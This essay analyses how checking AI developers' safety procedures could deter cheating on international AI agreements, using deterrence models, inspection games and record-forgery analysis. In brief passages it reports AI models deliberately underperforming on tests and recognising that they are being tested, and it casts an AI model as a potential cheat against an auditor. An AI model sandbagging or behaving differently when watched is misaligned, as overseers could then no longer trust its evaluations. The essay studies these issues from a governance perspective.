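# Procedural verification as a way to raise the cost of cheating on AI agreements

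## Checking procedures instead of results, and why it might deter cheating

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could require AI developers to follow set safety procedures and to let outsiders check that they did. Suppose such an agreement covers every large training run, in which a developer uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a new model. The threshold might be 10,000 H100-equivalents used for a month (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip). Before each run above the threshold, the developer must put its most recent model through a fixed set of tests, for example on whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff log the model version, date, settings and scores. Twice a year, inspectors visit, read the logs, compare them with the data centre's records of chip use, and question some of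 the people who ran the tests. The developer's declared project is the work it has reported and opened to these visits.

Procedural verification means checking that a party carried out agreed steps. If inspectors find that a developer did so, they still know rather little about whether its next model will be safe. Outcome verification means checking a property of the result itself, such as what a model can do or how it behaves. The same test can serve either purpose. Inspectors who confirm that the developer ran a biology test and logged the true score are verifying a procedure. If they run the test themselves and conclude from the score that the model could not help someone make a weapon, they are trying to verify an outcome.

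Most people would prefer to verify outcomes, but nobody yet knows how to do it well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that does not commit the UN itself, judged that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to verify them reliably to another party. The board thought several other things could be checked today or soon: how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training and use, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer complied with its safety-testing protocols. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise hold that rules can constrain the process of developing and deploying the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An inspector can check a claim like "the developer ran version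 3 of the test suite on this model before 1 March" more easily than "this model is safe", because it specifies a test, a model and a date, and there are records to examine.

### Why the procedures are unproven

A safety procedure is unproven if nobody has yet shown that it reduces the risk it targets. Tests before a training run are unproven in this sense, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

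A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to produce a working recipe for a pathogen may be unable to do so, or the testers may have prompted it badly or withheld a tool that a real user would supply. The model may also have refused or deliberately underperformed. Safety decisions depend on an upper bound on what the model can do, but a score gives only a lower bound.

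Developers know about this problem and correct for parts of it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, which lowers their scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it uses probes to detect refusals and counts each one as a success, which yields what the company calls a conservative upper bound on performance. This corrects only for refusals. At best, it caps the score on that test with those prompts and tools, and doesn't show what the model could do with better ones.

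The imagined agreement also has a weakness of its own. Its tests come before the training run, so they measure the previous model. Whatever the scores, someone must still extrapolate from them to the new model, which its developer expects to be more capable.

Test awareness also makes good test results weaker evidence, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well in the test and differently in use. In 2025 Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, often recognised that researchers were testing it. A year later Apollo Research, which tests models for other developers, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model,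 that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to weigh its results alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

Tests are still useful. If a model helps with the weapon during a test, its developer learns something important before the public does. But a clean result carries little weight. Other kinds of procedure have the same problem. An agreement might require a training step meant to make models more honest, but developers find out whether the step worked mostly by running tests.

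### The deterrence argument

Checking that developers ran the tests takes money and diplomatic effort, and the tests may achieve nothing. One argument for checking anyway is that it might deter defectors, meaning companies or states that join an agreement and secretly break it.

1. A party that carries out the procedure honestly leaves records and witnesses.
2. A defector that deviates must therefore do at least one of three things: falsify the records, run a hidden pipeline (a second, unreported development effort with its own chips, staff and data, beside the declared project), or trust insiders to stay silent.
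3. Each of these raises the defector's concealment cost, meaning what it spends in money, time and lost efficiency to hide the violation, or else raises the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the violation in a given period.
4. Nothing in premises 1 to 3 depends on the procedure making AI safer.
5. Some parties that would otherwise cheat will comply if cheating becomes expensive or risky enough.

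It follows that checking an unproven procedure can deter some cheating. Premise 5 is needed because a party considering cheating weighs the costs and risks against what it hopes to gain.

A lorry's tachograph, for example, records how long the driver has been at the wheel. Even if the legal limit on driving hours had no effect on accidents, a haulier who wanted to exceed it would still have to tamper with the device, run another lorry off the books, or count on the drivers to keep quiet. That burden comes from the record, so it does not depend on whether the limit is sensible.

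The UN Scientific Advisory Board named deterring deliberate violations as one of three functions of verification, alongside detecting non-compliance and letting parties demonstrate that they comply. It did not argue that checking procedures deters cheating, but the four routes to verification it proposed fit that argument closely: human audits, audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a developer did, and protections for whistleblowers. (An attestation is a signed statement, by a person or a device, that something happened.) A hard-to-falsify audit trail is a form of tamper-evident record, which is built so that others can notice later changes, and it makes forgery harder. Hardware checks make it harder to divert declared chips to undeclared work, and whistleblower protections make it riskier to rely on insiders' silence. If engineers can build the technical programme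 the board sketched, it would strengthen each branch of premise 3.

A critic who doubts that honest work leaves much of a trace could dispute premise 1. If AI agents run the tests and write the logs, few humans witness the work, and the evidence consists of files on the developer's own machines. Another critic could accept that traces exist but object that the list in premise 2 is incomplete. If honest compliance doesn't restrict anything a defector cares about, the defector might follow the procedure exactly and still do what the agreement forbids.

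People who think about intelligence services tend to doubt premise 3. A government can order its officials to forge records, fund a second project from a military budget and threaten anyone who talks, and it may regard the expense as trivial. A more technical doubt concerns false alarms, in which inspectors see signs of cheating by a party that is complying. When false alarms are common, inspectors learn to explain anomalies away and can dismiss a real violation as another clerical error.

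Premise 4 is hard to deny logically, because forging a log takes the same work whether or not the test behind it measures anything. But a critic can deny that this settles whether the checks are worth having. Inspectors' approval may lead governments and the public to believe that a model is safe when nobody knows that it is, and honest parties must bear the expense and intrusion of inspection in any case. Finally, sceptics about enforcement reject premise 5, at least between great powers, because discovery deters a state only if it expects bad consequences.

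### Two violations

"Cheating" in the conclusion covers two things. A defector may skip the procedure by starting the training run without the tests and falsely logging that it ran them. Or it may pursue forbidden development, such as a training run larger than the agreement permits. The deterrence argument applies to both, but it is much more valuable in one case than in the other.

A rough sum makes the point. Let *a* be the amount by which checks reduce the probability that a party skips the procedure, and *v* the harm that following the procedure would prevent. Let *b* be the amount by which the same checks reduce the probability of forbidden development, and *h* the harm that such development would do. The expected benefit of checking, before subtracting its costs, is then about

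*a* × *v* + *b* × *h*.

If the procedure does nothing, *v* is zero and so is the first term, however well the checks work. The second term is unaffected. If the checks lowered the probability of a forbidden project from 20% to 15%, they would be worth a twentieth of *h*, and *h* could be very large. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *b*.

If the procedures are unproven, *v* could still be above zero. Someone who thinks pre-training tests might prevent disasters can put a modest figure in the first term. But under premise 4, the defence of verification is meant to work even if the procedures are useless, so it can't rely on that figure. Most of the benefit it claims has to come from making forbidden development harder to hide.

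Two conditions follow. The first is that the agreement must forbid something. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research. Verification is central to the design because the parties do not trust one another. If an agreement prescribed tests but prohibited nothing, the only cheating to deter would be skipping the tests.

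The other condition is that the procedure's records must bear on the forbidden activity. Test scores bear on it very little, because a party could train an illegal model elsewhere without changing any entry. A complete account of chip use is more relevant, because a secret run on declared chips would leave hours that the developer has to explain. Similarly, a tachograph may do more to expose a smuggling trip than to prevent tiredness, since it shows when the lorry was moving. The most useful procedures for deterrence may therefore be dull ones, such as accounting for hardware and staff time, and the tests that attract most attention from safety researchers may contribute less. A negotiator who cared only about deterrence would choose different procedures from one who cared only about making models safe.

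### Where things stand in late 2026

The most advanced models come from American and Chinese developers, so the obvious parties to such an agreement are the United States and China. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The two sides announced a continuing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House wording reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

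In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the governments would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This comes closest to procedural verification, but sharing a method does not oblige either side to use it or entitle either side to check whether the other has. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue also included no commitment to slow AI development. Public statements about the incident channel did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

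President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a procedural commitment of a sort, since it requires a person to take a step before a machine acts. Bessent described no way for either government to check the other's compliance. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

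No known agreement in force obliges one state to let another check its developers' safety procedures. Where such checks exist, they are domestic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board pointed to laws and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China that provide for audits and require developers to report on their own systems, but it warned that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Voluntary checks between companies have also been difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not reach an agreement.

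Interest in the tools has grown faster than the diplomacy. On 28 July 2026, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", people from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for inspectors. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* connects the request to verification, arguing that with suitable technology the US and China could each slow down without having to take the other's word for it.

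The most detailed recent analysis of the bilateral case is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They draw on earlier cooperation between the two countries and ask how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. From the UN board's list, human audits seem to belong with oversight, cryptographic audit trails with proof, and checks built into chips or data centres with infrastructure. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry.

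Experts disagree about whether verification can be built into chips and how long it might take. The estimates that the UN board collected ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to impossible. Cheaper devices also have limits. Tamper-detecting power meters, which engineers could add to existing data centres, can show how much energy a chip uses but not what it is computing. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its contents, would probably not withstand every state-level attack. Developers might also get around checks that depend on the location of chips by renting data centres in other jurisdictions. The board therefore suggested starting with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both while the hardware matures. If governments take that advice, the first checks between states will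 be on records, and how well they deter cheating will depend heavily on how hard those records are to forge.

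## What a would-be cheat weighs

A record that is hard to forge deters only a party that would otherwise have found forging it worthwhile. Economists identify these parties with a model from the study of crime. In the essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

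Let *Y* be the income from an offence, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *p* the probability of conviction, and *U* a function that turns money into utility. The expected utility of the offence is then

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, who values a gamble at its average payoff, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. A fraud that brings in £1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of a £5,000 fine is worth £500 to them, and they will commit it unless honest work pays more.

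Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and that the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. He cited estimates from American state data on seven felonies, in which the probability usually had the larger effect, and inferred that offenders tend to like risk. There are no comparable estimates for parties to AI agreements, so the calculations below assume, for simplicity, that they are indifferent to risk.

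### The condition for compliance

A company or state that has joined an agreement has more to consider than Becker's offender. Membership is worth something to it, compliance costs it something, and inspectors may penalise it by mistake. Seven quantities are enough for a first calculation:

- *V*, the value of membership, such as access to other members' chips or markets
- *C*, the cost of complying with the procedures
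- *G*, the extra gain from secretly breaking the rules
- *H*, the concealment cost
- *F*, the penalty, meaning whatever a party loses once the others conclude that it cheated
- *p_c*, the chance that a party suffers the penalty if it cheats
- *p_h*, the chance that it suffers the penalty if it is honest, because of a false alarm

The chance *p_c* is lower than the detection probability if some detected violations go unpunished. If inspectors detect 60% of violations and half of those lead to a penalty, *p_c* is 0.3.

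Complying pays *V* − *C* − *p_h* × *F*. Cheating pays *V* + *G* − *H* − *p_c* × *F*, with no *C*, because this cheat skips the procedures. *V* appears in both expressions and cancels out. (If the others would expel a cheat, the loss of membership belongs in *F*.) Complying therefore pays more than cheating when

(*p_c* − *p_h*) × *F* + *H* > *G* + *C*.

The penalty deters only through the difference between *p_c* and *p_h*. If inspectors accuse honest and dishonest parties equally often, even an enormous penalty gives nobody a reason to be honest. The concealment cost does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish. With no penalty, a party will comply if *H* alone exceeds *G* + *C*, so someone who doubts that great powers will punish each other can still accept that concealment costs deter cheating.

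### What a new procedure changes

Suppose that negotiators add a procedure to the agreement, such as a monthly log of which staff worked on which model. A cheat must now falsify another set of entries, which raises *H*, and inspectors have another place to find a contradiction, which raises *p_c*. But honest developers have to keep the log too, so *C* rises. Their staff will sometimes fill it in wrongly, so *p_h* rises as well. Writing Δ for the change in each quantity, the procedure strengthens the incentive to comply by

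*F* × (Δ*p_c* − Δ*p_h*) + Δ*H* − Δ*C*.

This can be negative. A burdensome procedure that generates many false alarms and is easy to fake gives parties an additional reason to cheat.

The cost of compliance matters less for some violations than for others. A developer that skips the required tests saves the cost of running them. A developer that trains a forbidden model in a hidden pipeline usually can't, because it has to keep its declared project looking normal, and it therefore performs the procedures there as a front. Cheating then pays *V* + *G* − *C* − *H* − *p_c* × *F*. *C* is now the same on both sides, and the condition becomes

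(*p_c* − *p_h*) × *F* + *H* > *G*.

Even an expensive procedure does not add to the temptation to cheat if the cheat has to perform it anyway. This favours the deterrence argument, because forbidden development is such a case, and it is the kind of cheating that is most important to prevent. In intermediate cases, a developer runs the cheap tests and fakes the expensive ones, saving part of *C*. The cost still affects whether honest parties join at all.

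A modeller who said they had no formal training in computer science or game theory made up figures for an AI agreement in 2026 that illustrate how the terms interact. On a single scale, which could be billions of euros, *G* is 0.35, *C* is 0.20, *H* is 0.10 and *F* is 1.46. The chance of a penalty is 0.50 for a cheat and 0.06 for an honest party. The left side of the original condition is then 0.44 × 1.46 + 0.10, or 0.742, and the right side is 0.55. Complying therefore beats cheating by 0.192, or by 0.392 if the cheat must keep up the appearance of complying.

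Raising the concealment cost by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, adds 0.05 to the margin, while raising *p_c* by half, from 0.50 to 0.75, adds 0.365. This favors spending on detection, but the result depends on the starting values, which combine a low concealment cost with a large penalty. In general, each percentage point of *p_c* adds a hundredth of *F* to the margin. If the penalty were a tenth as large, raising *p_c* by half would add less than 0.04, so raising the concealment cost by half would add more, though at that penalty neither would prevent cheating.

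If the staff log raises *H* by 0.03, *p_c* by 0.05, *C* by 0.04 and *p_h* by 0.02, then by the same calculation the margin grows by about 0.034. If the log causes a few more false alarms, raising *p_h* by 0.05 instead, the penalty terms cancel out and the margin shrinks by 0.01, so the log does more harm than good.

These sums also treat *H* and *p_c* as fixed by the agreement, but both depend on how the developer chooses to cheat. With the figures above, forging records costs 0.10 and carries an expected penalty of 0.73, for a total burden of 0.83. Suppose the developer could instead use an undeclared data centre at a cost of 0.30, including the upkeep of a front, with a 40% chance of a penalty. That burden is 0.884, so forgery is the better option. If inspectors then improve their examination of records and a forger's chance of a penalty rises to 75%, the burden of forgery goes up by 0.365.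 But the developer switches to the data centre, so its actual burden goes up by only 0.054.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a verification regime is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is, because a cheat has to get around only one part. This holds if no practical obstacle, such as a very high cost, keeps the cheat from using the weakest part, and if the cheat doesn't combine small violations in several places. Under those conditions, a new procedure adds much to deterrence only if it closes the route that cheats would otherwise have taken.

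### When the gain is too large

If breaking the agreement would bring a decisive lead in AI, *G* might be far above 0.35. If *G* is 5 and the other figures stay the same, the right side of the condition is 5.20. Even if every cheat suffered the penalty, the left side would be only 0.94 × 1.46 + 0.10, or about 1.47. To make complying worthwhile, *p_c* would have to be about 3.55, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping up a front takes only 0.20 off the right side, so with these penalties and costs, no probability of detection would deter cheating.

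One way to deter cheating is to raise the penalty. Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best to convict very few of them and punish those few very severely, since catching people is expensive and a large fine costs society little more than a small one. In an AI agreement, though, false alarms would sometimes bring that severe penalty on honest parties. With *G* at 5 and *p_c* at 0.50, *F* would have to be above 11.6 to deter cheating, and an honest party would then expect to lose about 0.70 to mistaken penalties. In the same invented example, membership is worth 0.48, or 0.28 after compliance costs, so the honest party would do better to stay out. Inspectors would have to get false alarms below about 2.6% for a penalty to deter cheats and still keep honest parties in.

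Higher concealment costs could deter cheating instead, but *H* would have to rise from 0.10 to about 4.6. Whether any procedure could impose costs that high depends on who pays them, since a state has more to spend than a company.

The result for *G* = 5 also rests on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the cheat keeps its gain after discovery. That is realistic if inspectors arrive when the forbidden model is finished, because the developer can copy it and hide the copies. It is less realistic if they arrive halfway through training. Suppose that whenever a cheat suffers the penalty it also loses the gain. Complying then pays more when

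*p_c* × (*F* + *G*) − *p_h* × *F* + *H* > *G* + *C*,

and with *G* at 5 this holds once *p_c* is above about 80%. That is demanding but possible. With a larger *G*, the required chance gets closer to certainty without reaching it. Much therefore depends on when discovery comes. *Timely inspection and deterrence* builds this into the analysis with a critical time, the longest interval within which inspectors must detect illegal activity if the agreement is to achieve its purpose.

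Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solved a game of this kind for two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI, one of them six months behind the other. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. The rival's only sanction is to restart its own programme, which returns both to the race. Compared with complying, a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to make cheating unattractive. At that level, a secret advance would still succeed about 68% of the time. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

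Gan's model has no concealment cost. If hiding the programme costs the cheat 0.2 whether or not the rival finds it, the required detection probability falls from 32% to about 23%. Lost time may matter more than money. In the model, the lagging country needs 12 months to catch up in secret, with the same small chance of discovery each month. If concealment stretched this to 18 months, the same monitoring would have about a 44% chance of finding the programme in time. A procedure that delays a hidden programme therefore raises the detection probability even if it produces no evidence itself.

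In the model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster, in 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Stopping it takes increasingly intensive monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost to both countries exceeds what cooperation is worth to them after about 19 months. If the two countries start level and any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the cheat is ahead as soon as it begins.

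### When inspectors respond

So far *p_c* has been a given, but inspectors decide how often to inspect based partly on what they expect the other side to do. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. Someone deciding whether to speed, for example, is playing a game against the police.

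Game theorists began to study such inspection games in the 1960s, for arms control and disarmament, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, surveyed the field, which now extends to auditing and environmental surveillance. The simplest version has one developer and one inspector, who choose at the same time. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Developer complies | Developer cheats |
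|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |

The inspector loses 1 unit by visiting. Undetected cheating does 5 units of harm, and cheating that a visit interrupts does 1. The developer gains 1 by cheating but incurs a penalty of 2 if the inspector visits.

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the developer always complied, the inspector would stop visiting to save the cost. The developer would then cheat, the inspector would start visiting again, and the developer would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other no better option. The inspector visits half the time, which makes the developer's expected payoff from cheating 0 (½ × 1 − ½ × 1), the same as from complying. The developer cheats a quarter of the time, which makes the inspector's expected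 payoff −1.25 whether it visits or not.

If the penalty doubles to 4, a developer caught cheating ends up with −3, and a visit rate of 25% is enough to make it indifferent between cheating and complying. The inspector cuts back to that rate. The developer still cheats a quarter of the time, because its rate of cheating is whatever makes the *inspector* indifferent, and the inspector's payoffs haven't changed. This is Tsebelis's result that, in equilibrium, a higher penalty reduces the frequency of enforcement but not of crime.

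Making cheating harder to hide runs into the same difficulty. If hiding it lowers the developer's payoff by an extra 0.5, the inspector again needs to visit only 25% of the time, and the rate of cheating again stays at 25%. Cheating stops only if hiding it lowers the payoff by more than the developer could gain, which here is 1. Taken at face value, this is a serious problem for the claim that burdening a cheat deters cheating, because inspectors respond to the burden by visiting less often, which cancels its deterrent effect.

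Changes on the inspector's side do affect how often the developer cheats. If a visit costs the inspector 0.5 instead of 1, the rate of cheating falls from 25% to 12.5%. If a visit still costs 1 but catches only four cheats in five, the rate rises to 31%. False alarms also raise the rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same game with an AI model as the potential cheat and an automated auditor as the inspector, and its formula includes what a false alarm costs the auditor. If every visit to an honest developer brought a false alarm that cost the inspector 1, the rate in the example would rise from 25% to 40%.

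Procedures therefore differ in how well they withstand Tsebelis's objection. A tamper-evident log of chip use makes inspection visits cheaper and more likely to expose a cheat, so, unlike a procedure that is merely tiresome to fake, it reduces cheating even when inspectors respond to incentives.

### Inspectors who commit in advance

The result depends on inspectors being free to cut back when they expect compliance, so it no longer holds if they can commit to a schedule in advance. For example, the inspector could announce that a lottery, which the developer can verify, will trigger a visit each period with a probability just above 50%. Cheating then gives the developer a slightly lower average payoff than complying, so the developer complies every time. The inspector's average payoff improves from −1.25 to about −0.5. Von Stengel (2014) proves this for two-by-two games of this form in *Recursive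 Inspection Games* and credits the idea to Michael Maschler's 1966 work.

Committing to an inspection schedule also makes penalties and concealment costs effective again. Doubling the penalty or adding 0.5 to the cost of hiding lowers the inspection rate needed for full compliance to just over 25%. This halves the number of visits without allowing any cheating.

The commitment is hard to keep. After several years without a violation, a government that pays for inspections will be tempted to skip some, and a developer that notices will start to cheat. Writing the lottery into the agreement and paying for the visits in advance would help. Gan's countries similarly pay for monitoring before they decide whether to comply.

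A fixed quota of visits can also leave periods in which the developer knows no visit will come. Von Stengel showed that when an inspector has fewer inspections than periods and can commit to a plan in advance, the other side behaves legally while inspections remain, then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it intends. If an agreement allows one visit in two half-years, and the penalty equals the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first half-year with probability one third, and otherwise in the second. If the visit comes in the first, the developer cheats in the second. An independent lottery in each period would avoid this, but its cost would be less predictable.

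In von Stengel's game, an inspector can find a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens, which fits an illegal activity that leaves no trace. Records relax this assumption, because an inspector who arrives in December can read the entries for March. If nobody could forge the log, a single visit at the end of the year could expose a violation from any month, though possibly too late to take away the cheat's gain. This may be the best reason to include record-keeping in an agreement with few inspections.

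People may also not behave as the mixed equilibrium requires. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, reported two laboratory experiments and concluded that harsher punishment does deter crime, because people think only a few strategic steps ahead. The field evidence is less clear. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, noted that many field studies had not found less crime where punishment was higher, a result consistent with the equilibrium. The experiments are weak evidence about states, because an intelligence service that plans a violation for years probably thinks further ahead than a laboratory volunteer.

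Agarwal and colleagues pointed out that players who learn gradually will not necessarily settle at the mixed equilibrium. So they trained a pair of language models, one to write code and one to check it, while a controller kept adjusting the rewards of both. This reduced false answers on programming problems by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. The controller's counterpart in an agreement would be a body that regularly revises penalties and inspectors' incentives, but states renegotiate far more slowly than a training program updates rewards.

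### The price of a false record

In the simple game, an inspector who visits learns the truth, but under procedural verification the inspector mostly sees records that the developer made. Avenhaus and colleagues treat the inspected party's ability to manipulate data as part of what makes inspection a game. Economists have studied how to design contracts and tests when people can falsify the facts but must spend resources to do so.

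*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers two people who share risk, one of whom has an uncertain income and can misrepresent it at a cost. For example, a farmer who has insured a harvest might hide grain and report it as a loss. If hiding a pound's worth of grain costs 30 pence and the insurer pays a full pound for each pound of reported loss, the farmer will hide grain. If the insurer pays less than 30 pence, the farmer has no reason to. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that removes the motive to lie therefore covers only part of each pound of reported loss, which leaves the farmer poorly insured. Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract overall may accept some falsification in return for better insurance.

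An AI agreement should keep the reward for each record below the cost of faking it. If one clean test log unlocks a training run worth billions, a developer will spend a great deal on a false log. The agreement could instead release computing power in stages and require a separate record for each. This works only if each record takes separate work to forge, so it would fail if a single program could falsify them all.

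In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) asked how to design a pass-or-fail test when the party being tested can secretly alter what goes into it, as carmakers did with devices that lowered emissions during official tests. The regulator wants to approve only products that meet a baseline standard. The producer wants approval regardless, but its costs rise the further it departs from the truth. A higher cost of falsification always helps the regulator, which supports making records harder to fake.

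To make the best use of that cost, the regulator should set the pass mark above the baseline and rely on acceptable producers to exaggerate their scores. Suppose approval is worth 1 to a producer, the baseline is a score of 0, and each point of exaggeration costs 0.5. If the pass mark is 0, a producer with a true score of −1 gains by paying 0.5 to cheat. If the pass mark is 2, the same producer would have to pay 1.5, which is more than approval is worth, so it doesn't cheat. But a producer with a true score of 1, which deserves to pass, now has to pay 0.5 to reach 2. This would be a problem in an AI agreement, because inspectors who found the exaggeration would take it for a sign of cheating, and *p_h* would rise.

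The easier falsification is, the worse even the best test becomes. The regulator has to approve some bad products at random so that their makers have less reason to cheat, and if falsification is easier still, it also has to reject some good ones. When falsification takes no effort, the regulator learns nothing useful from the test unless it can detect the falsification itself. Perez-Richet and Skreta found that such detection adds most when falsification is easy, as may soon be normal for test logs. If an AI system can write a convincing log with almost no effort, *H* is close to zero, and any deterrence from the log has to come from the inspectors' chance of recognising a forgery.

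## Falsifying the records

Inspectors' chances of recognising a forged log depend on which other records it has to match. Suppose the biology test in the imagined agreement has 2,000 questions, the developer's model attempts each one five times, and the agreement bars the next training run if the model answers more than 20% correctly. An honest test leaves at least six records. The test plan, written beforehand, sets the questions, the tools and the pass mark. The code version identifies the exact software that gave the model the questions and graded its answers. The chip-use log shows which chips ran which job and for how long. The test also leaves the raw outputs (the model's 10,000 answers), the sign-off of a second employee who reviewed them, and a summary report with the score.

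| Record | What it must agree with |
|---|---|
| Test plan | The questions that appear in the raw outputs; a date earlier than the test |
| Code version | The grading rules in the plan; the marks that the same code gives on a second pass |
| Chip-use log | The number, length and times of the raw outputs; the other jobs on the same chips |
| Raw outputs | The plan; the answers that the same model gives if someone repeats the test |
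| Reviewer's sign-off | The reviewer's hours and file access; the outputs as they stood on that day |
| Summary report | The score computed from the raw outputs; the decision to start the next run |

Suppose the model scored 38% and the developer wants to report 12%. The developer can change the figure in the summary in seconds, but anyone who regrades the outputs will get 38%. To prevent this, the developer could replace 2,600 correct answers with wrong ones, but the outputs would then no longer match what the model produces under the logged settings. It could instead alter the grading code. A biologist who read a few dozen answers would then find correct ones marked wrong, and the altered code would give different scores on earlier tests that used the original. Either way, the reviewer must sign off on false records or never see the originals.

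A party that skips the test altogether has to add a made-up job to the chip-use log. If the chips listed for that job were doing other work at the time, the party also has to change the entry for that work.

All this makes it laborious to alter records piecemeal, but it hinders a developer much less if the fraud is planned from the start. A single program could generate all six records from one imaginary test, so they would agree with each other. A more convincing forgery would be a genuine record of something else, such as a real test of a weaker model filed under the stronger model's name. The developer would have to do just as much testing, but it would be able to go ahead with its training run.

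### Anchors outside the developer's control

Checking a developer's records only against each other can show at most that they are consistent. Testing whether they are accurate requires an anchor, meaning something the records must match and the developer cannot rewrite, such as electricity use, network traffic or released models.

A released model is the simplest thing to check the records against. If the developer puts the tested model on sale, outsiders can ask it the same 2,000 questions and compare the result with the reported 12%. Scher (2026) suggests comparing a developer's records with its product releases in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a catalogue of 28 possible verification mechanisms. The comparison is imperfect because developers often modify a model between testing and release, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous questions. It is impossible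 if the developer keeps the model to itself.

Electricity use is poor evidence of whether a test took place. If each answer runs to 3,000 tokens (word fragments), the whole test produces 30 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, that takes about four chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips uses 240,000 chip-hours a day, so the test makes no visible difference to its electricity bill. A month-long training run on all those chips uses 7.2 million chip-hours and is far harder to leave out of the records. Physical measurements are therefore much more useful for detecting forbidden training than for detecting a skipped test.

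Even for training, a meter leaves a cheat a lot of room. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assumed a perfect meter that nobody could tamper with and asked how much hidden computing it would fail to rule out. The difficulty is that an arithmetic operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost varies with the voltage, the number format and the data, all of which the operator controls, while the inspector sees only the total. If an honest operator might have spent anywhere between *r_low* and *r_high* joules on each declared operation, a cheat can do the declared work at the low end and spend the difference elsewhere. The energy budget then allows hidden work of up to

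[(*r_high* − *r_low*) × declared operations + slack in overheads] ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.

Overheads here include cooling and idling. The hidden work must also fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free on the chips.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 of capacity. When inspectors could repeat the declared work and observe the chips' operating settings, the limit fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case. On 10,000 chips, a cheater could hide the work of at least 4,100 chips without these checks, but at most about 590 with them in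 the most favourable case.

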